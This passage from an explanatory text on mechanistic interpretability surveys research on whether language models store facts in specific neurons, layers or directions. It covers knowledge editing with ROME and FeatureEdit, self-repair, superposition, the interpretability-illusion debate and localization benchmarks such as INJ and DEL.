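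Chen and colleagues tested whether features lead to better changes in the weights than neurons do. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, each with six wordings, and then tried to erase them. The neuron method zeroed every outgoing weight of each located neuron. Their own method, FeatureEdit, used each feature's direction to pick out individual weights in the same matrices and zeroed only those.

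| Measure (approximate) | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Erased on the original wording | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Erased on other wordings | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FeatureEdit did better on every measure, and its gain on other wordings addresses the main weakness of knowledge neurons. But after editing, the model answered about 30% of unrelated questions incorrectly, which is too much damage for practical use. The models had also learned these facts in a short extra round of training, and facts from pretraining may be harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues call their way of translating features back into weights suboptimal.

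Other evidence casts doubt on the advantage of learned features. Chen and colleagues reported that these features scored about four times as high as neurons on interpretability, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* found a much smaller gap between MLP memories and learned features. Researchers have since found that suitably constrained random dictionaries can match trained ones on several tests of interpretability and causal editing. Tests of whether learned features locate facts better than neurons should therefore include a random dictionary as a control.

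### How much of the hypothesis survives

BERT-base has too few neurons for the strictest version of this idea, in which each fact has its own neurons. At 4.13 neurons each, the 27,738 facts in Dai's experiment would need about 114,600 neurons, and BERT-base has 36,864. ParaRel covers only a tiny part of what people write about, so the real shortage would be far greater. In a looser version, facts can share neurons, but each fact still has a fixed set, however the fact is worded. The low consistency scores are strong evidence against this version, particularly in LLaMA 3, the newest model tested.

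The experiments do support the weaker claim that, for a given prompt, a few neurons can have far more influence on the answer than most others, and that some of them respond mainly to one relation or one grammatical category. This is causal localization of how a model expresses an answer to a particular prompt, and it can help explain a single prediction. But an editor has little reason to expect that changing those neurons will change the fact in every wording without changing other facts.

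## Is a fact kept in one place or spread over many?

A fact with no fixed set of neurons may be spread over the network in several ways. The network may recall it in stages, with different parts doing different steps. It may add up small contributions from many parts. It may hold several copies of the fact, any one of which is enough. Or other parts may change their output to compensate when one part fails.

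These arrangements make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter disables a part. Suppose "Seattle" gets 4 points in an intact network:

| Arrangement | Invented network | Points lost after disabling one part |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | One part identifies the landmark, and a later part turns this into 4 points for its city | 4 |
| Pieces | Four parts add 1 point each | 1 |
| Copies | Two parts each record the city, and a later part adds 4 points if it receives at least one record | 0, if the disabled part is one of the two records |
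| Compensation | A main part adds 4 points, and a backup adds 3 only when the main part is silent | 1, if the disabled part is the main one |

Pieces and compensation both cause a loss of 1 point here, so the experimenter has to look at the other parts to tell them apart. The other parts don't change with pieces, but the backup rises from 0 to 3 with compensation. The result also depends on what we measure. Neurons B and C in the earlier Space Needle network are pieces if we count points, but they look like copies if we only check which city scores highest. Real networks mix these arrangements.

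### The route from subject to answer

Meng and colleagues had proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this route by blocking it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

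Attention knockout stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). It sets the attention scores for those connections to minus infinity, so their weights are zero after the softmax. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the answer becomes less likely, the blocked connections must have been carrying information used to predict it.

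Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In the Space Needle prompt, the last token would therefore first receive the information that the answer should be a city, and later receive information about the building.

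Geva and colleagues examined what the model stores at the subject's position by multiplying the residual stream there by the unembedding matrix and reading off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens on these lists also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore collect many facts about the subject, whichever one is needed to complete the prompt.

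Attention in the upper layers then extracts the requested fact. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer sent the last token an output whose top word was the model's answer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When attention did this, the answer's average rank in the subject's residual stream was only about 1,000, so attention was doing more than passing on the highest-ranked word.

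Some of the knowledge also seems to be in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. The links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and an editor that changes only MLP weights leaves them all in place. But the links only approximate what the heads do, because Geva and colleagues derived them from the weights using token embeddings instead of the richer vectors that the heads receive.

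Even the most damaging cut left the answer with 40% of its probability, though cutting a link should destroy the answer if recall is a simple chain. Some information may have reached the last token in layers below the blocked window, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also have other evidence for the answer that doesn't depend on the cut link.

### Evidence that adds up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several such sources of evidence. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 hand-written prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", that covered ten relations. They measured how much each attention head added directly to the score of each possible answer, and how much of that came from each token the head read.

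Four mechanisms contributed to the right answer:

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read from "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers at the last token also promote many countries at once.

Italy ranks first because it is the only candidate that all of them promote. The model's next answers, Albania and Rome, reflect the same process. Albania is a country but the wrong one, and Rome fits the building but isn't a country. Subject heads respond even when their information is useless. For example, one promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

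Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One simple circuit adds a point to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always gets 1.5 points. Neither circuit could do the job alone, because "true" needs both points to beat "false". The network answers "true" for 12, which earns both points, and "false" for 8, which earns only one.

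However, a component can help recall a fact without storing any part of it. A relation head that promotes every country contains nothing about the Colosseum. Disabling it could make the right answer less likely, but it would do the same for every other landmark, so an editor who wanted to change one fact would have no reason to touch it. Recall can therefore be spread over many components even if the information the subject heads read is stored fairly compactly.

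The evidence covers a small set of very common answers, such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues did not test how much each mechanism matters. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject as models grow.

### Does the network keep spare copies?

Copies are harder to demonstrate. The degenerate knowledge neurons described earlier behave like copies, but the softmax function alone can produce that behaviour. Another test is to count how many whole layers can be replaced before the network stops producing the fact.

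In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) tested where models store arbitrary information that they could only have memorized. They gave 15% of the training examples in 12 text-classification datasets a wrong label and fine-tuned four 12-layer models until the models had learned these labels. They then swapped in layers from a model trained on the correct labels, or reset layers and retrained them on the correctly labelled examples. On a scale where changing all 12 layers counts as 100% forgetting, changing the single most influential layer usually caused less than 15%. In two cases described in detail, both with a small model called OPT, complete forgetting required changing 7 to 10 layers.

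Such gradual forgetting could occur whether the layers hold copies of a memorized label or pieces of it. The analysis of the hidden states favours pieces, since the layers gradually moved a mislabelled example towards its wrong class. But fine-tuning had adjusted every layer of these small models to learn at most a few thousand arbitrary labels, and facts learned in pretraining may be stored differently.

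Work on larger models found memorized text to be more vulnerable. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters can recite exactly for 32 tokens when given the preceding 32. The lower layers were the most involved in learning and forgetting these passages. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in those layers, stopped the final model from reciting them, which suggests that the network had no complete spare copies elsewhere.

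The small set may still contain only part of the passage, because breaking one stage of a process is enough to stop the output, wherever the rest of the information is stored. Verbatim passages may also be more fragile than facts, because one wrong token ends an exact recitation, whereas the same fact can appear in hundreds of different training sentences. Of the four arrangements, complete copies have the weakest direct support.

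### How later layers respond to damage

A network can also recover from damage without a spare copy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with the output it produces on an unrelated prompt and lets all later layers react.

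On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the layer's own contribution, because later layers made up for much of the loss. For layers in the middle of the network, they restored about 70% of it. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, since removing a layer may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

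Sometimes another attention layer compensated by contributing more. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made layer 20 take over part of its role. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer stopped promoting that answer. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts during training, so learning to cope with dropout can't explain the compensation.

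Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, so removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

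Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later parts of the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A rule such as "later layers repair 70% of the damage" therefore does not hold for individual prompts.

Part of the repair comes from the normalization step, the rescaling that the simplified equations at the start left out. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

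change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02 (both invented), removing the same head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization alone offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 that the head contributed. In the real models, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

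They also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 point to an answer and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's reaction, so the net loss is only 0.3. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

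Neither normalization nor such a neuron needs to store the fact, because both only change how strongly the remaining evidence counts. Self-repair is therefore poor evidence of a second copy unless an experiment shows that a later part of the model supplies the answer itself, as some of the backup attention layers may do.

Layers also partly cancel each other in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and a layer corrected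 more when the previous layer's addition was larger. It was absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, the family used in many of the early experiments on locating facts. Evidence about how long information persists in GPT-2 XL's residual stream may therefore not apply to newer models.

### Repair in one pass and relearning

Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network and changes no weights, so the later layers return to their usual behaviour if the experimenter puts the disabled part back. Relearning comes from further training, which changes the weights. A network with no self-repair could still relearn, for instance if training strengthened a connection that had been too weak to matter, and one with strong self-repair might be slow to relearn. Measurements of self-repair therefore can't replace a relearning test.

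Further training can also make a model forget. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and other texts at different phases of pretraining billion-parameter models, and found that a model could forget the texts if they stopped appearing in the training data. Eichin and colleagues estimated the effects of individual training updates and found that updates from other data tended to counteract the memorization of frequently repeated passages. Whether further training restores or weakens a piece of knowledge depends on the data, and a test of self-repair doesn't vary the data.

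### Three features in two neurons

Knowledge can also look scattered because the experimenter is measuring it in the wrong coordinates. Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, but needs to represent three landmarks. It can give each landmark a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- Space Needle: (1, 0)
- Eiffel Tower: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Colosseum: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a landmark, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the matching components of that landmark's direction, adds the products and sets any negative total to zero. When only the Space Needle is present, the totals before this last step are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only the Space Needle. The same method works for each of the other two landmarks. If the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower appear together, each registers at only 0.5, and if all three landmarks appear, they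 cancel out. Representing three landmarks with two activations in this way is called superposition, and it works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

Each landmark here takes up exactly one direction, and a detector for that direction finds it perfectly when the landmarks appear one at a time. But each neuron helps represent more than one landmark. Disabling the first neuron removes the Space Needle and weakens the other two landmarks to 0.75. Disabling the second leaves the Space Needle intact but makes the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum indistinguishable. Someone who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that the knowledge is spread over the whole network, and would miss the directions.

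Editing by direction therefore has an advantage over editing by neuron, but the crowding still causes side effects. ROME changes a matrix that acts on the raw activations, before any later layer discards the negative totals. In this example, using ROME to edit the fact about the Eiffel Tower would also shift the outputs for the other two landmarks half as far in the opposite direction.

Chughtai and colleagues saw possible signs of superposition in factual recall. The same attention heads handled closely related answers, such as "France" and "Paris" or "basketball" and "NBA", which suggests that the model stores these features together. How networks compute with features stored this way remains an open problem. Related features are hard to separate, which also complicates attempts to remove whole capabilities, because these often share parts with skills worth keeping.

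### Overriding a fact and deleting it

These findings help explain how an edit at one layer could override what many others add, as Hase and colleagues suggested. Suppose six layers each add half a point for "Seattle" to the stream at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", while "Portland" has 1 point from elsewhere. Seattle leads 3 to 1. An edit at any one of these layers that adds 3 points for Portland puts Portland ahead 4 to 3, even though all the points for Seattle are still there. The attention heads that later read the subject then pick up a stronger signal for Portland.

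Deletion is harder, because removing one layer's half point still leaves Seattle ahead by 2.5 to 1. Bringing Seattle down to Portland's level would require finding and removing at least four of the six contributions. Even then, Seattle would keep one point, which might be enough for another prompt or further training to bring the answer back.

In newer models, the next layer might partly cancel the edit, if the pattern that Patrawala and colleagues found also applies to edited outputs. ROME would probably compensate by finding a stronger value, since it optimizes the value with the later layers in place.

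Researchers have tested some links in this explanation directly. Attention knockout experiments show that the last token depends on information from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, and Hase and colleagues showed that edits succeed across most of GPT-J's depth. The evidence for the additive account is mainly measurements of direct contributions. Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the main relation heads and found no average loss in performance, which supports their claim that these heads don't depend on the subject.

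The claim that an edit outweighs the old fact is still an inference. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ROME may insert a "loud" fact, which is strong but not very precise, and leave a full explanation of ROME to future work. A direct test would measure how much each layer and head contributes to "Seattle" and to "Portland" before and after the edit. If the claim is right, much of the support for "Seattle" should remain after the edit.

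The evidence on deletion is also indirect. McGrath and colleagues disabled layers at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME changes what an MLP layer writes at the last token of the subject. Their experiments, like those of Rushing and Nanda, replaced activations for one forward pass and left the weights alone. They show that the effect of disabling a part can badly understate its contribution, but not how much of a fact survives when someone permanently deletes the weights behind it.

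## Does a successful edit prove that the fact was there?

Locate-then-edit methods use a location to choose an edit. Many researchers also reason in the other direction and treat a successful edit as evidence that they had found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers pick a site by some heuristic, change the model's internal states there, and count it as support if the behaviour changes as expected. Written out, the argument needs a premise that is easy to overlook:

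1. A localization method picks out site S as the place where the model keeps a fact.
2. Changing S changes the model's answers about that fact in the expected way.
3. The change would probably have failed if the model kept the fact somewhere else.
4. Therefore the model probably keeps the fact at S.

How strongly a successful edit suggests that the fact was at the edited site depends on how often edits succeed at other sites. Suppose an edit succeeds 96% of the time at the site that holds the fact. If it succeeds only 4% of the time at other sites, one success multiplies the odds that the edited site holds the fact by 24. If it succeeds 95% of the time at other sites, those odds rise by only about 1%. ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J was above 96% at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tested, so a successful ROME edit at one of those layers is almost no evidence of where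 the fact was.

To test whether a successful edit proves that the fact was there, an experimenter has to edit other sites of the same size, using the best edit available at each. A poor edit can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model stores at that site.

### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

Wang and Veitch ran this test on inference-time intervention, a method that makes a model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

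The method trains a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picks the 16 heads (out of 1,024) whose probes are most accurate. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on truthful ones, then adds a multiple of this difference to the head's output each time the model generates a token. Other language models grade the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score is the product of the two grades, so a model can't score well by giving noncommittal answers.

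With this intervention, the 16 chosen heads did far better than 16 sets of 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like a well-controlled result, and many papers would have ended there.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the heuristic intervention with an optimized one. They trained the model to prefer the truthful answer in each of 6,560 pairs, but allowed only a small change to each layer. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one list, and let W_h be the matrix that writes head h's output into the residual stream. The edit adds

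(a·o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

to the stream, where training chooses the vectors a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

Optimizing over all the heads gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, much better than the heuristic had achieved. Optimizing over the 16 chosen heads did about as well, but often so did optimizing over the same random sets that had looked useless under the heuristic. The success with the chosen heads is therefore weaker evidence that truthfulness is located there than it would seem on its own.

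They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full optimization, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. If the same share held across the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness alone, although a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 70 to over 400. At a rate of 5 in 24, 98% of random sets of 16 would contain at least one such head, which would help explain why random sets did so well. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head still matters, but probing didn't identify the heads that worked.

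### Why the chosen heads had looked special

The heuristic favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activations to choose heads and to set the direction of the edit. A probe is accurate when a head's outputs differ clearly between truthful and false answers, which is also when the difference between the average outputs is a reliable direction to push in. At a head with an inaccurate probe, that difference may be mostly noise, and adding noise to a head's output is unlikely to make a model truthful. The first comparison may therefore have reflected how well the heuristic could estimate a direction at each head more than how much each head could influence the answers. Wang and Veitch raised this possibility, which is why they then optimized the edits.

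The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions even with optimized edits. These questions compare the probabilities of answers the experimenter supplies, and a model can rank a truthful answer above a false one without being likely to write either. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads might matter more for what the model knows than for what it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

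The optimized edits are also less local than they seem. The restriction applies to b, which determines what the edit writes, but a can draw on every head in the layer, so an edit to one head can vary in strength with what the other 31 compute. Wang and Veitch allowed this on purpose, to get closer to the best possible edit, but a constant strength would have been a stricter test of what a single head can do. Sets of 16 heads can also differ in their number of trainable weights, because a set scattered over many layers gets more a vectors than one concentrated in a few.

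Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone cannot support localization, whatever the behaviour. Their example shows that inferring localization from a successful edit can fail even when the evidence looks very strong. It does not show how often the inference fails, because truthfulness is a general tendency that training may be able to shift from many places, and one fact about one building might be different. A second line of research explains how an edit to a fact could succeed at a site that plays no part in recalling it.

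### Waking a pathway the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a single direction instead of a whole layer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and measures how far each activation extends along the direction v. The patch then gives the second activation the first one's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

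patched activation = h₂ + (v·h₁ − v·h₂)v

Researchers often find a direction v by optimizing for the patch that best changes the answer. If the patch works, it's natural to conclude that the model represents the relevant information along v.

Makelov and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which adds up to x. Only the third neuron passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

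Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as replacing the third neuron, although it uses only the two neurons that do nothing in normal operation. The first neuron's value differs by 4 between the runs. The patched direction combines the first two neurons, so the patch splits this difference between them and raises each by 2. The second neuron now has a value it never takes on real inputs, and its outgoing weight of 2 turns the increase of 2 into the missing 4 points.

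MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions of its input. Activations can differ between two prompts along a discarded direction without affecting the output. But that direction can control the answer when combined with one that affects the output and is normally inactive.

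Makelov and colleagues found this in a task where GPT-2 small has to name the person John gave the book to. Some attention heads encode which of two names came first, and later heads use that information to copy the right name. An MLP layer sits between them, which earlier research had found to be unimportant for the task. Nevertheless, the researchers used optimization to find a direction in that layer, and patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the discarded part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, which can't have stored anything about the task.

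They then turned to facts in GPT-2 XL. The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, drawn from eight relations. For each pair, they looked for a direction at the last subject token that would make the model give one subject's answer for the other. They found such directions in many MLP layers. Again, the effect disappeared without the discarded part, and replacing the whole activation had almost no effect.

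ROME edits closely resemble these patches. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, which computes a single number from any activation and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that number. A patch along a direction does much the same. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues constructed a slightly more general intervention on one direction that closely approximated each ROME edit. When they removed the discarded part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

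This suggests that a ROME edit can work by making a layer's output depend on information about the subject that previously had no effect on it. That information is available in many layers because the residual stream passes through all of them, so the edit could succeed whether or not the layer had stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer this as the reason editing and tracing disagreed in Hase's experiments. A successful edit is therefore not good evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. ROME can still be a good editor, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model.

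### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Several developers of the search method that finds such directions disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticizes.

Their main objection is to the test that removes the discarded part of a direction. In the copying network, the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a discarded part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which keeps only 20% of the patch's effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the one neuron that does the copying also counts as an illusion. The misleading direction keeps 40% of the effect, so the test rates it above the good one.

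The result depends, however, on whether we rescale the remaining part to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires. If we do, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but this network has only one output, so there is only one direction left to patch. Either way, the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one here, and Wu and colleagues' objection holds for the toy example. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the two directions, so calling one of them illusory assumes that neurons and layers are meaningful units.

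Wu and colleagues also think the name experiment found very little, because the MLP patch changed the model's choice in at most 4.2% of cases. They add that a percentage reduction can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 small typically favoured the right name by 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower this to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial shift for one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

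Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Many directions could produce the desired answer for one pair, so success there doesn't show that a direction represents anything. Makelov and colleagues partly agree in the conference version of their paper, where they note that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But a ROME edit is also fitted to a single fact, so the experiment is still relevant to editing, even if we learn little from it about how the model represents landmarks.

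Wu and colleagues argue that the directions are real properties of the network's geometry, not illusions. Still, when they repeated the name experiment, they too found that the MLP layer had hardly any usable information about name order. Neither side's argument justifies inferring from a successful patch that the fact is stored at the patched site, and the result with random weights is hard to reconcile with that inference.

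### Controls that make an edit informative

The most basic control is to make the same edit at random sites. If the chosen site were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random sites. The random sites should be of the same kind as the chosen site and similarly active, and the edit should be optimized separately at each, or the comparison will have the same flaw as the heuristic. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) raise the same issue for removing knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*.

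The edits at each site must also be allowed to change the same number of weights, and by the same amount. Other settings, such as the learning rate, can differ. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads worked better with higher learning rates, and used 0.0001 for all heads but 0.002 for single ones. If the limits are loose enough, edits may succeed at nearly every site, so it's more informative to find the smallest change that works at each. Even that may not show which site affects the answer. In the Space Needle network, neuron B affects the answer and neuron A doesn't, but making "Portland" win takes the same total change to the outgoing weights of either one.

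A useful localization score should also predict how well edits work across many sites and facts. Hase and colleagues tested this with regressions, and a single successful edit at the top-scoring site can't show it.

Finally, the effect should carry over to prompts that weren't used to find the site. This test would rule out many of the directions fitted to one pair of facts, but it isn't enough by itself, because the misleading direction in the name task also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates.

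Makelov and colleagues found a more convincing direction in the residual stream just after that MLP layer. Patching along it changed the model's choice in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after they removed the part that has no effect on the name-copying heads. The direction was also close to the one to which those heads' attention was most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions). The earlier heads that signal the order of the names also wrote along it. Unlike a successful patch, these checks show which components produce the information and which use it.

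## How do localization methods do when the true location is known?

Even a well-controlled edit is only indirect evidence of where a fact is stored, because nobody knows where it ended up during pretraining. One shortcut is to treat the neurons found by one localization method as the right answer and score other methods against them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that this is circular. A high score shows only that two methods agree, and both could be wrong in the same way.

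To know the true location of a piece of knowledge, an experimenter can choose it before the model learns that knowledge. The experimenter trains the model on information it can't have seen before, updating only certain weights. Those weights are the ground-truth location, so the experimenter can check directly whether a localization method finds them.

### One new sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created known locations by training selected MLP neurons to store new sentences. Their INJ benchmark (short for injection) uses 156 sentences that define things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They used two versions of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, all trained on older text. For each sentence, they started from the original model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of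 the neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorized the sentence.

A localization method is then given the trained model and the sentence, and picks a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer. Its recall is the share of the trained neurons that it picks. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so training 1% of them means training about 369. If a method picked 369 neurons at random, about four would be right. The best method got about 183 right, a recall of 49.5%. When it picked 5% of the neurons (1,843), it found about 322 of the 369 trained ones, but more than 1,500 of its picks were wrong.

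Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Zero-Out** switches off each neuron alone and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.
- **Activations** ranks neurons by the size of their activation multiplied by the length of their value vector.
- **Integrated gradients** is the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- **Slimming** comes from research on shrinking networks. It multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number m and minimizes (prediction error on the text) + λ × (sum of all |m|). The second term pushes every m towards zero, so the neurons that keep a large m are the ones the model needs most.
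- **Hard Concrete** works like Slimming but pushes each m towards either 0 or 1, because in the final test a neuron is either off or on.

The table gives recall in percent when the experimenters trained 1% of the neurons and each method picked 1%.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
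| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method found the trained neurons better than chance, but integrated gradients still missed 87% of them in the larger Pythia model. Chen and colleagues used related methods, so such errors may explain some of the differences they found between wordings.

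Zero-Out did badly even though it tests every neuron, because it switches them off one at a time. One percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL is about 3,000, and when that many help to produce one sentence, switching off any one of them makes little difference. Slimming and Hard Concrete did much better, probably because they adjust all the neurons together.

The recall figures may understate how well the methods find neurons that matter. The ground truth consists of the neurons that could change during training, and some of them may have changed very little. Correctly leaving these neurons out lowers a method's recall. Finding an untrained neuron that helps produce the sentence, perhaps by supplying its grammar, doesn't raise it. When the experimenters trained only 0.1% of the neurons, so that each had to contribute more to producing the sentence, the best method in each model found between 47.5%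 and 58.9% of them by picking as many neurons as were trained.

### Switching off the neurons found

INJ can't show whether the methods find memories formed in ordinary training. Each model also has only one injected sentence, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can tell one memory from another. Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark, DEL (for deletion), to test both. They collected 505 passages that each Pythia model could reproduce almost word for word and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including famous quotations, the MIT software licence and the digits of pi. For the Pythia models, they prompted with the first 32 tokens and checked the next 48.

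The true location is unknown in this case, so the test measures what the model forgets. The experimenters switch off the neurons that a method has found for one passage and count how many of its tokens the model now gets wrong. They also count the characters that would have to change to restore the passage, since a single token can contain several digits of pi. The model should still remember the other passages and predict ordinary text as well as before.

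Chang and colleagues switched neurons off and made no other edits, because an edit that adjusts weights freely might succeed even at the wrong site, as Hase and colleagues had found. Switching neurons off is less likely to succeed at the wrong site, but it can miss neurons whose role other neurons can fill.

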